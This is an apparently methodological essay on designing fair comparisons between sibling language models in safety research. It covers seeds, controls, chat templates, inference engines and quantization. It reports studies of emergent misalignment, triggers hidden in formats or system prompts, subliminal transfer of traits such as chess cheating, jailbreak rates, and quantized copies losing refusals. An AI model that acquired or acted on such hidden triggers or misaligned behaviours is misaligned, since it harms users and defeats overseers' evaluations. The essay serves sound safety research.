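Pretraining adds further variation, as the ten Pythia seeds showed for general benchmarks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small base models, three from each of 25 training corpora, and gave each the same safety training twice with different seeds. They measured how often the 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests. When they compared two corpora using one model from each, the ranking disagreed with the ranking by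 six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. The standard error of a corpus's score was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 with three, as expected from averaging independent runs (3.44/√3 = 1.99). The standard deviation between corpora was only 3.5 points.

The seed for the safety training changed only the order of the examples, yet it accounted for 19% of the variance between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the corpus for 49%, though all three figures have wide margins of error.

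Recording the seed does not make a pretraining run repeatable. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, code and data, and checked whether the new models failed on the same prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the correlation between these runs was 0.844, close to the 0.814 for runs with different seeds and well below the 0.985 for copies of one base model. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny rounding differences that result can grow over a long run. A laboratory therefore needs to keep its baseline's weights, because it can't recreate them from the seed.

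### Stop at the same point

Siblings need to match in how long and how fast they trained. In the experiments of Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness rose or stayed level after the first epoch, while earlier studies had disagreed about the direction of change. Matching the number of epochs isn't enough, because a larger dataset means more steps in each epoch. Fraser and colleagues warn about this and gave both of their datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, the same number of question-and-answer pairs. But Dolly's pairs are longer. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for five epochs cost them $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, which suggests that Dolly holds about twice as much text. Some of the difference between the two datasets' effects could come from the amount of text rather than its content.

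Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code, depends heavily on these settings. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the effect in GPT-4o and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task it was learning. Checkpoints saved during training showed that the misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with another, so two teams that stopped at step 20 could have reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

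A checkpoint from the middle of a long training run is not equivalent to the end of a shorter run. Many schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a ten-epoch run stopped at epoch five has not had the small final updates that a full five-epoch run would include.

### Record which model wrote the data

If a model wrote the training data, even a complete copy of the text is an inadequate record. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt to make a model (the teacher) fond of a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model (the student) on the rest. The student then tended to name the same animal as its favourite, although it had been fine-tuned only on numbers.

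A simplified version of their theoretical argument explains why the meaning of the text may not matter. Call the shared starting weights w₀ and the teacher's weights w₀ + d, where d is the small change that produced the trait. Near w₀, the outputs of teacher and student on any given text differ by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap of that step with d is

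dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, the student moves towards the teacher or at worst sideways. The argument requires shared starting weights, because the same d could have a quite different effect in a model that began elsewhere.

Models can pass on skills this way, as well as preferences such as a liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer 11,000 instructions unrelated to spelling. Fine-tuning a copy of the original model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control copy, fine-tuned with the same instructions, settings and seed but on answers written by the original model, scored 26.6%. The gap between the two copies comes from which model wrote the answers.

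In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess and trained a student on its number sequences. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for the controls. This student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which carry more information than the written numbers, so the letter-counting result is a better guide to what can happen with an ordinary dataset.

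The effect can weaken or disappear when the training method or system prompt changes. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of the added set and disappeared when they trained all the weights. One student model that had inherited a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate for the original model was 8.9%. A safety test that uses a different system prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

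Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did obtain transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. When teacher and student shared a base model in their experiments, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than any control, with a median gain of 35.3 points. When the starting weights and data order both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen models for three animals. These results are compatible, because an experiment with few runs would easily miss such a small effect. The danger is greatest between models that share a base, as sibling models usually do.

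If a misbehaving sibling model writes the harmless answers for a control, the control may inherit some of the misbehaviour, and the comparison will then understate the effect of the intervention. The record of a dataset should therefore name the exact version of the model that wrote it, along with the system prompt, temperature and seed. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training on it, so a researcher who repeats only the training will underestimate the variation.

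### Choose a control

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untouched base | A difference in starting weights | Whether the content, the format or the training procedure caused the change | One more test |
| A fine-tune on harmless data of the same size and format | Effects that any similar fine-tune would have | Which feature of the harmful data mattered | One more fine-tune per seed |
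| A sibling trained from scratch with one difference | Knowledge left over from before the intervention | Chance differences between pretraining runs | One more pretraining run |

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its untouched base shows whether it has become less safe, which may be enough for someone deploying it. A researcher also needs to know what the base had already learned. Fraser and colleagues describe their two models as instruction-tuned, meaning that the developers had trained them to follow requests, but the paper's links lead to the versions without that training. If the links are right, some of the measured harm may come from a model learning to follow instructions in general, rather than from a loss of refusals. The control with self-written answers would not reveal this, because an untuned model's own answers teach it little about following instructions.

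Research on emergent misalignment relies on control models fine-tuned on harmless data. Betley and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2025, also fine-tuned models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither dataset caused the broad misbehaviour. The secure-code result rules out coding data in general as the cause. The educational code also contains security flaws, so the flaws alone can't be the cause, and the apparent intent behind them must matter.

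Schreiber and Goldstein found that even training on secure code weakened alignment somewhat, so they counted only the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code. They tested 12 open models with two seeds. Taken alone, one seed gave a significant effect in two models and the other in five. A control trained on harmless data accounts for the effect of the training procedure but not for chance, so both the control and the model it is compared with need several seeds. The choice of test questions also matters, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found misbehaviour that appeared only when prompts resembled the insecure-code data.

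Fine-tuned controls are less useful for claims about what a model never learned, because fine-tuning can suppress knowledge without removing it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained the baseline on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject fell from 42.97% for the baseline to 35.37% with the strictest filter, while the average on general tests barely changed, from 56.05% to 55.53%. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing material, far more than models whose developers had only suppressed the knowledge after training.

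Even these sibling models differ in more than the filtered documents. The filtered models trained on some documents twice to reach 550 billion tokens with less data, and for some models O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with other scientific ones. They also list only one model for each combination of filters, so any single pair could differ by chance. The main result still holds, because four differently filtered models all scored between 33.99% and 36.75% on the biology questions. Smaller or less consistent gaps are weaker evidence. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, one filtered model scored 54.05% and another 47.29%, compared with 47.08% for the baseline. Chance or the replacement documents may explain the first model's 7-point gain better than removing biology documents does.

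Cost limits how often anyone can use this design. Each pretraining run took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations and about 1,800 times as many tokens as one of the 305-million-token fine-tuning attacks in the same study. Five fine-tunes of GPT-4o-mini on Dolly would cost about $190 at the price Fraser and colleagues paid. For a claim about the effect of a fine-tune, several control fine-tunes on harmless data, each with a different seed, are a better use of money than one pretrained sibling, because the controls start from exactly the same weights as the model being tested.

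Comparisons between safety repairs also need a shared starting point. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers typically test each repair on their own damaged checkpoint and score it with their own judge. One repair may then look better only because its model was easier to fix. The library includes a fixed, logged recipe for damaging a model by fine-tuning, so every repair can start from the same weights. A single damaged checkpoint could still favour one repair by chance, so researchers should run the recipe with several seeds and try every repair on each resulting checkpoint.

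## Match the text the model reads

A researcher who types the same question to two sibling models may still give them different inputs, because each can come with its own tokenizer and chat template. The template also wraps every fine-tuning example, so a model can learn to behave differently with the template than without it.

### One question, three inputs

Suppose the question is "How do I pick a lock?" and the model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. The researcher could send the question in any of these forms:

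| Input | Before the question | After the question | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Nothing | Nothing | 7 |
| Chat template | A start-of-turn marker, the word "user", a line break | An end-of-turn marker, a line break, a start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant", a line break | 15 |
| Chat template with default system prompt | A start-of-turn marker, the word "system", a line break, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.", an end-of-turn marker, a line break, then everything in the cell above | The same as in the cell above | 35 |

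Each word, punctuation mark, line break and marker counts as one token in these lengths, which is close to how Qwen's tokenizer splits this text. In the longest input, 28 of the 35 tokens are text that nobody typed.

The documentation of ExLLama, a software package for running models, lists the sentence about Alibaba Cloud as the default system message for Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models. The template adds it whenever a conversation has no system message. A researcher who leaves out the system prompt to test the model without one therefore gets the longest input. Supplying an empty system message produces a different input, with an empty system turn. To get the 15-token version, the researcher has to edit the template or assemble the text by hand.

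Default system messages also vary between models. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to the model family, Qwen models have had no default system message since Qwen3, so anyone who compares Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 on default settings changes the system message along with the weights. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which evaluates the Dream and LLaDA model families, notes that only Dream's tokenizer inserts a default system message. *Dating the Model* (2026) puts a current date in the system message and reports that such hidden dates affect test results. If a template fills in today's date, a baseline tested in March and a fine-tuned copy tested in June will have read different text.

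Tokenizers can add differences that aren't visible on the page. The letter A and the letter A with a space before it are usually different tokens. Many multiple-choice tests use the probability the model gives each option letter, so the script has to look up the form of the letter that the model would produce after "Answer:". A script written for one model version may look up the wrong token for another and record a low score for a model that favoured the right answer. Similarly, if a tokenizer doesn't list a turn marker as a special token, it splits the marker into ordinary pieces of text, and the model doesn't receive the signal that a turn has begun.

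### A base model and its chat-tuned sibling

These problems are hardest to avoid when one sibling is a base model, trained only to continue text, and the other is a copy fine-tuned to hold conversations. A base model that receives the raw question about locks may continue with more questions, as if completing a list from a web page. This is neither a harmful answer nor a refusal. The chat template makes an answer more likely, but the base model may have seen few or no examples of the template's markers in training. The chat-tuned sibling has the opposite problem, since raw text lacks the markers used in its safety training.

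A chat template in a model's repository doesn't show that the model learned to use it. *DUET* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that the base versions of two Qwen3 models ship with chat templates, and the base version of Dream has one too.

The researcher can give both siblings the same text, give each its native format, or do both. Identical text keeps the running conditions fixed, so any difference in scores comes from the weights, but the text may suit one sibling much better than the other. Native formats show how the models behave in normal use, but the difference in scores then includes the effect of the template, so it would be wrong to attribute it to training alone. Running both siblings in both formats takes twice as many tests but shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of format.

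*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) took the last approach. In knowledge distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. The study compared students trained in the chat template with the original instruction-tuned students, and tested each group with and without the template. The trained students were more vulnerable to harmful requests in both formats, across three model families and two benchmarks, though the size of the effect varied with the format. These results support the claim that this kind of training reduced safety, but not any single figure for how much.

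### How much the format can change

The size of the emergent misalignment effect can depend heavily on the prompt format. In a poster for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues reported the share of misaligned answers from base models they had fine-tuned on secure or insecure code. They used two templates, one that called the speakers "User" and "Assistant" and one that called them "User_1" and "User_2".

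| Training data | User_1 and User_2 | User and Assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 1.57% | 2.59% | 1.02 points |
| Insecure code | 5.55% | 58.19% | 52.64 points |

Insecure code raises the rate over secure code by 3.98 points within the first template and by 55.60 points within the second. The second estimate is about 14 times the first, though the training code is the same. The result makes sense if the model learns something about whoever wrote the insecure code. What it learns would then apply to the assistant that later answers questions if the writer is labeled "Assistant", but to one more anonymous participant if the writer is labeled "User_2".

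The poster doesn't name the base model. It is probably Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a *Nature* article that doesn't include these four figures. In their conference slides, Betley and colleagues mark the experiment as later than the paper they had submitted, and they give no sample sizes or error bars. A gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be noise, but 58% is a weak basis for comparison with other studies. The poster attributes the difference to the template used in fine-tuning. If each model was tested in the same template it was trained in, as seems likely, the table can't show whether the difference comes from learning under the "Assistant" label or from answering under it. Separating the two would require testing each fine-tuned model in both templates.

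The *Nature* article has a clearer example of the base-model problem. After fine-tuning on either code dataset, the base model answered every question with code, even questions about boredom or dinner parties. The researchers therefore placed each question inside a small web application, written with the Python toolkit Flask, for the model to complete. In that setting, the base model trained on insecure code gave many misaligned answers, more than its instruction-tuned counterpart. The instruction-tuned model also gave more misaligned answers in the Flask setting than to plain questions, so comparing the base model in Flask with the instruction-tuned model in plain text would have exaggerated the difference.

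Even with matched prompts, the two models may have been scored differently. The researchers raised the minimum coherence score for counting an answer from 50 to 95 to exclude answers that merely contained insecure code. The article's supplement gives the higher cut-off only for base models. If the instruction-tuned sibling kept the lower one, its answers were filtered less strictly. The researchers also advise caution about the absolute numbers.

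Format effects also appear in models that can answer plain questions. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers significantly more often when Betley and colleagues asked them to answer in JSON, a structured data format, or as Python strings. The Python format raised the rate in every one of these models, including some that had shown no emergent misalignment on the original questions, so testing only those questions would have missed their misalignment.

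The effect still appears in many recent models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four families it tested, including Qwen3.5. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight open models and found an average increase of 0.236 for Qwen3-8B, on a scale with a maximum of 1, but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The near-zero result may well mean that the newer model resists the effect. Given what the Python format revealed in other models, testing it again in the format of the training data would make that conclusion much safer.

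### Why models learn the format along with the behaviour

Evans (2025), one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, suggested an explanation for it in a talk. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than from a well-meaning one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The model could fit the data by becoming more malicious only on coding requests, but none of the examples rewards good behaviour elsewhere, so nothing stops the change from spreading. The change remains strongest on prompts that resemble the training data.

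Once the data also includes ordinary conversations, the model fits all its examples best by misbehaving on coding prompts and behaving well on the rest, and the format makes the two easy to tell apart. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by mixing insecure code with helpful chat data in various proportions. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. A system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%.

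The *Nature* article cites a finding that at least 75% of the training examples must be insecure code to produce emergent misalignment, and it presents dilution with harmless data as a possible remedy. The results above show that this threshold applies to the standard questions, and that a much smaller share is enough when the questions are in a coding format.

They also weaken the inference about intent that researchers drew from the educational-code control. *Conditional misalignment* found that GPT-4.1, after training on the educational data, misbehaved significantly when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. The original test left out any such mention, though one accompanied every bad example in training. Intent may still matter, but the control looked safe partly because it was tested in a format that differed from its training data.

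The cue can be a topic as well as a layout. In another experiment from the same paper, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but none to someone bored on a road trip.

Mismatched formats can also make two studies disagree. Researchers had reached different conclusions about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that no single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the test, whose standard questions are short. Lengthening them changed the measured misalignment substantially in both model sizes.

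The same caution applies to comparisons between harmful datasets. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, compared with the 20% that Betley and colleagues found for insecure code in GPT-4o. In a comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a forum post about the advice datasets, a reader pointed out that these datasets have the same form as the test, in which a person asks for advice in plain English and receives it. The insecure code dataset does not have this form. Bad advice may therefore produce higher rates because it resembles the test, not because it corrupts the model more. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing both fine-tuned models on plain questions and on coding questions.

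### A control with an accidental trigger

A default system prompt can accidentally become part of the intervention, as it did in an experiment described on an online forum. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations to make a well-behaved control, but the fine-tuned model gave more misaligned answers than the original. The conversations had no system message, so the chat template had added its default, which begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", to all 10,000 examples. The template had also added it to the test that was meant to be neutral.

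The experimenter then tested both models on 26 questions with the full default prompt and with only "You are a helpful assistant". The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 4.99% of the time with the identity sentence and 2.08% without it. The original model gave none in either condition. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts any effect that the sentence already had on the original model from its effect on the fine-tuned one:

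(4.99 − 2.08) − (0.00 − 0.00) = 2.91 percentage points

Two more seeds gave 4.16 and 3.68 points. Each zero means the model gave no misaligned answers out of 650, so the true rate could still be almost 0.5%.

The identity sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent. With the sentence, 1,084 of 1,300 answers passed the coherence check, compared with 1,257 without it. The scoring rule dropped incoherent answers before calculating the misalignment rate, and a smaller denominator raises the rate even if the number of misaligned answers stays the same. Counting all 1,300 answers in each condition gives 46 misaligned answers with the sentence (3.54%) and 24 without it (1.85%), which shrinks the gap to 1.69 percentage points. This method is also imperfect because it treats every incoherent answer as harmless, but the misalignment rate is higher with the sentence under both methods.

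It is less certain how broad the effect is. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the average gap was only 0.04 points. Nearly all the effect came from 18 questions the experimenter added, mostly requests for practical advice, and three questions accounted for 47% of it. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the fine-tuned model responded to the sentence, but only weak evidence that the sentence made it broadly malicious.

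It also lacks the control needed to identify the cause, a copy fine-tuned on the same conversations without the identity sentence. If that copy responded to the sentence just as strongly, fine-tuning in general would explain the sensitivity better than the sentence's presence in training.

### When sensitivity to format is a real finding

One referee for the *Nature* article came close to dismissing all of these format effects as artefacts of the test. According to the published review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the referee objected that the Flask setting looked too much like the training data to support a claim of emergent misalignment. The researchers agreed that the setting was similar but replied that the answers often had nothing to do with insecure code. For example, when asked to complete a web page for a bored user, the model told the user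 to hurt themselves.

The reply is convincing on whether the behaviour exists. A model that gives such answers inside a code file has a safety problem, since people use language models inside code files every day. A model that misbehaves only under its default system prompt will misbehave for everyone who keeps the default. But the objection is sound for claims about how often the behaviour occurs. A rate measured in a setting close to the training data doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere, and it can't be compared with a sibling model's rate on plain questions.

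A researcher therefore needs to know whether a format effect comes from the model or from a mistake in the comparison. If the siblings received different text by accident, giving them identical text removes the part of the gap that the mistake caused. If the fine-tuned model has learned a trigger, the gap remains when the text is identical, and it grows or shrinks as the researcher adds or removes the trigger. The original model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data should respond to the trigger much less. The results of the "evil numbers" experiment in the *Nature* article fit this pattern. GPT-4o models trained on number sequences with sinister associations misbehaved most when the questions imitated the layout of the training examples. Models trained on ordinary number sequences showed almost no misalignment in any layout, and the original GPT-4o showed none, so the layout alone did not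 cause the misbehavior.

Changing the cue in training gives stronger evidence than changing it only in the test. If a model trained with a different system prompt responds to that prompt instead of the original, it learned the cue from the training text. The tests should include an irrelevant prompt of the same length, because length alone can shift the result.

No list of test prompts can cover every possible trigger, but some prompts are more likely to reveal one. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied a method that adds a prompt asking for the bad behaviour during training and leaves it out afterwards, so that the behaviour stays tied to the prompt. Prompts that produced internal activity more like that of the training prompt brought back more of the bad behaviour, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording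 did. A test without the added prompt matches the training text of an ordinary fine-tuned copy but not that of a copy trained with this method. Some of the apparent improvement may come from that mismatch, so both copies need to be tested with and without the prompt.

### Compare the token numbers

Papers often print their prompt templates, but a printed template may not match exactly what the model received. For example, *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* prints its templates with extra line breaks for readability, and models read line breaks as tokens. The reliable record is the list of token IDs the model received.

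The researcher should save that list for every test prompt and every sibling, just before the engine passes it to the weights. A list saved earlier can miss later changes, such as the start-of-text token that some inference engines add. If the siblings share a tokenizer, a short script can compare the lists and report the first position where they differ. For the lock question, both templated inputs begin with a start-of-turn marker, but the second token is "user" in one and "system" in the other. Converting the numbers back into text shows what has been added. Checking every prompt is safer than checking a sample, because a template can follow different rules when a conversation includes a system message or a list of tools.

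Siblings with different tokenizers will have different token IDs even for the same text. The researcher can convert both lists of IDs back into text, leaving special tokens visible, then compare the resulting text and check separately that each tokenizer treats each marker as a single token. In a test of native formats, the lists should differ only in the ways the researcher planned and wrote down beforehand.

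The training examples need the same check. In the forum experiment, the original and fine-tuned models received identical test inputs, so comparing those inputs would have shown nothing wrong. Converting a single training example back into text would have revealed the identity sentence before the experimenter trained the model.

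## Match the inference software and numerical precision

Two runs with the same weights and token IDs can still produce different answers. Inference engines do their arithmetic in different orders and at different precisions, and some also have default settings that change the prompt or how the next token is chosen. These defaults and some kinds of quantization have the largest effects, and either can be mistaken for the effect of a fine-tune.

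### From a rounding error to a different answer

Many engines store numbers in a 16-bit format, float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones from there to 4,096. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between two of these, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

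2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

Each token a model produces depends on billions of additions. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores and then adds the partial results, and inference engines differ in how they split it. The order of addition can change the result, even in a higher-precision format. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

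The same engine can also split a sum differently from one moment to the next, usually because the number of requests in the batch changes. A question can therefore get different answers at quiet and busy times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch sizes as the largest source of such differences. Another common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit.

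Rounding matters most when two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring float16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Suppose that after the question about picking a lock, a model scores "I", which would begin a refusal, at 20 + 1/64 and "Sure" at 20. If no other token is likely, their probabilities are 50.4% and 49.6%, and greedy decoding always picks "I". If another engine's rounding lowers the score of "I" by two steps of 1/64, greedy decoding always picks "Sure". The model then continues from "Sure", which makes instructions more likely than a refusal.

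Many such changes don't affect safety. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), rounding changes the next word of a sentence from "eggs" to "butter", and the rest of the text may then diverge too.

### Five engines, one set of weights

Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and float16 weights. They sent one request at a time and applied the chat template themselves to keep batching and templates the same across programs. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst of the six programs.

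| Model | Maths (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 |

On a fourth test, which covers factual knowledge, no gap exceeded 1.4 points. The science test has only 198 questions, so a 3.5-point gap is about seven questions. The maths test has 1,319 questions, and its two large gaps are far too big to come from chance differences in a few tokens.

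Many answers can also change even when total scores are similar. On Ollama, 27.37% of the DeepSeek model's final answers to the maths questions differed from those from the reference program, far more than the 16.6-point difference in score. The choice of engine can even change which of two closely matched models scores higher. On the science test, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 35.86% to 33.33% on the reference program but lost by 35.35% to 35.86% on LMDeploy. The largest maths gap persisted on another type of GPU, at 17.2 points, and engine differences remained when Pape and colleagues replaced greedy decoding with random sampling.

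The 8.9-point difference in jailbreak success also came from the DeepSeek model. The other model tested with jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.1 8B, resisted nearly all the attacks on every engine. A researcher who tested only Llama would have concluded that the engine hardly matters for safety.

### Correct the defaults first

Most of the large maths gaps came from two default settings. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the prompt even in raw mode, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared, including the digits and words that a maths solution has to repeat. In the usual formula, the engine divides a positive score by the penalty, so a score of 20 becomes 18.2, a drop of more than 100 float16 steps.

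Pape and colleagues corrected each setting separately and ran the maths test again:

| Engine and model | Default settings | Without the added token | With the penalty off | Reference program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% | 78.47% |
| Ollama, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.30% | 82.64% | 75.97% | 84.23% |
| LMDeploy, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 73.54% | 78.24% | Not tested | 78.47% |

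Removing the added start-of-text token raised Llama's score by 8.34 points on Ollama, and DeepSeek's by 7.35 points on Ollama and 4.70 on LMDeploy. Turning off the penalty raised DeepSeek's score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67. DeepSeek's two gains on Ollama add up to 19.02 points, more than the whole gap, so the two problems probably overlap. Neither change affected Qwen3 4B, whose template uses no start-of-text token and whose score stayed the same without the penalty.

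The remaining differences come from numerical drift, the build-up of small rounding differences from layer to layer. Pape and colleagues switched off several speed optimizations one at a time and found that none consistently helped or hurt scores. No change moved a maths score by more than 1.1 points. One of the optimizations, prefix caching, reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's science test score by 3.54 points on Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp.

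When two tokens had exactly the same score, LMDeploy also let a race between GPU threads determine which one it chose. Replacing this with a fixed rule lowered the DeepSeek model's science score by 3.54 points and barely changed its maths score. So unpredictable GPU timing can affect scores after all, at the step where the engine picks a token.

Pape and colleagues traced these causes only on the maths and science tests. The same defaults may explain much of the 8.9-point jailbreak gap, but the paper's results don't show how much.

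Readers of most papers can't check for these problems. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used a language model to find 9,018 whose experiments ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 with no link to code, only 820 (36%) named the inference engine. Even then, readers couldn't tell from the name Ollama alone whether the penalty was on. Of the GitHub repositories that papers linked to, 63% listed the software the code needed, though such lists don't always give exact versions.

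### Quantized copies can lose refusals

Quantization changes the stored numbers, so its effects can be much larger than those of rounding during a calculation. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a quantized copy needs a safety test if it still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats were several levels of GGUF, which the llama.cpp family of software uses, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

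Kadadekar classed a copy as a "hidden danger" if its writing quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The last column gives the largest change in refusal rate, measured with a judge model.

| Format | Copies tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.73 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 0 | 2.73 points |
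| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 1 | 8.18 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 1 | 16.36 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.82 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.36 points |

If a paper says only "4-bit", the copy it tested could therefore refuse almost as often as the original or have lost most of its refusals. The format may not be the only cause of this difference, since the AWQ and GPTQ copies ran on Hugging Face's software rather than the llama.cpp family. Quality scores did not reliably predict safety, because each quality measure was positively correlated with each safety measure in some models and negatively correlated in others.

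The size of the largest loss depends partly on the grader. On the study's main refusal measure, a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68.18 points, almost 17 more than the largest GPTQ change recorded by the judge model. The study also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, and for one Mistral copy this method and the judge differed by 65.45 points. Kadadekar then had Claude Sonnet 4 regrade 11,470 answers. Its grades matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and every hidden danger was still classified as one. The large losses are therefore very probably real, but their exact sizes are uncertain, and the study doesn't show whether they also occur in much larger models.

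A second study found smaller average losses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 520 harmful instructions, running each model at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in a 4-bit format called NF4. After correcting for grading errors, they estimated that 4-bit quantization lowered the refusal rate by 3.6 points on average. The drop varied widely between models. By their corrected phrase search, the refusal rate fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but by less than 1 point in both Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 8 bits, the average refusal rate rose slightly.

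Abbas and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal, which found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on the safety of most models. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and format, as Kadadekar's table suggests. A comparison between a 16-bit original and a 4-bit fine-tuned copy therefore also needs a 4-bit copy of the original. Tests of knowledge removal need the same control, because quantization can restore knowledge that a developer tried to remove.

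### When the grader produces the change

Phrase searches are common because they take little compute, but they fail in simple ways. Abbas and colleagues first searched for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of each answer. This missed refusals that came after a long introduction and refusals from one model family that wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe. Two people labelled 100 answers to check the search. It found only a third of the refusals to harmful instructions in that sample, although the sample deliberately included many of its known failures. A corrected version found 80%.

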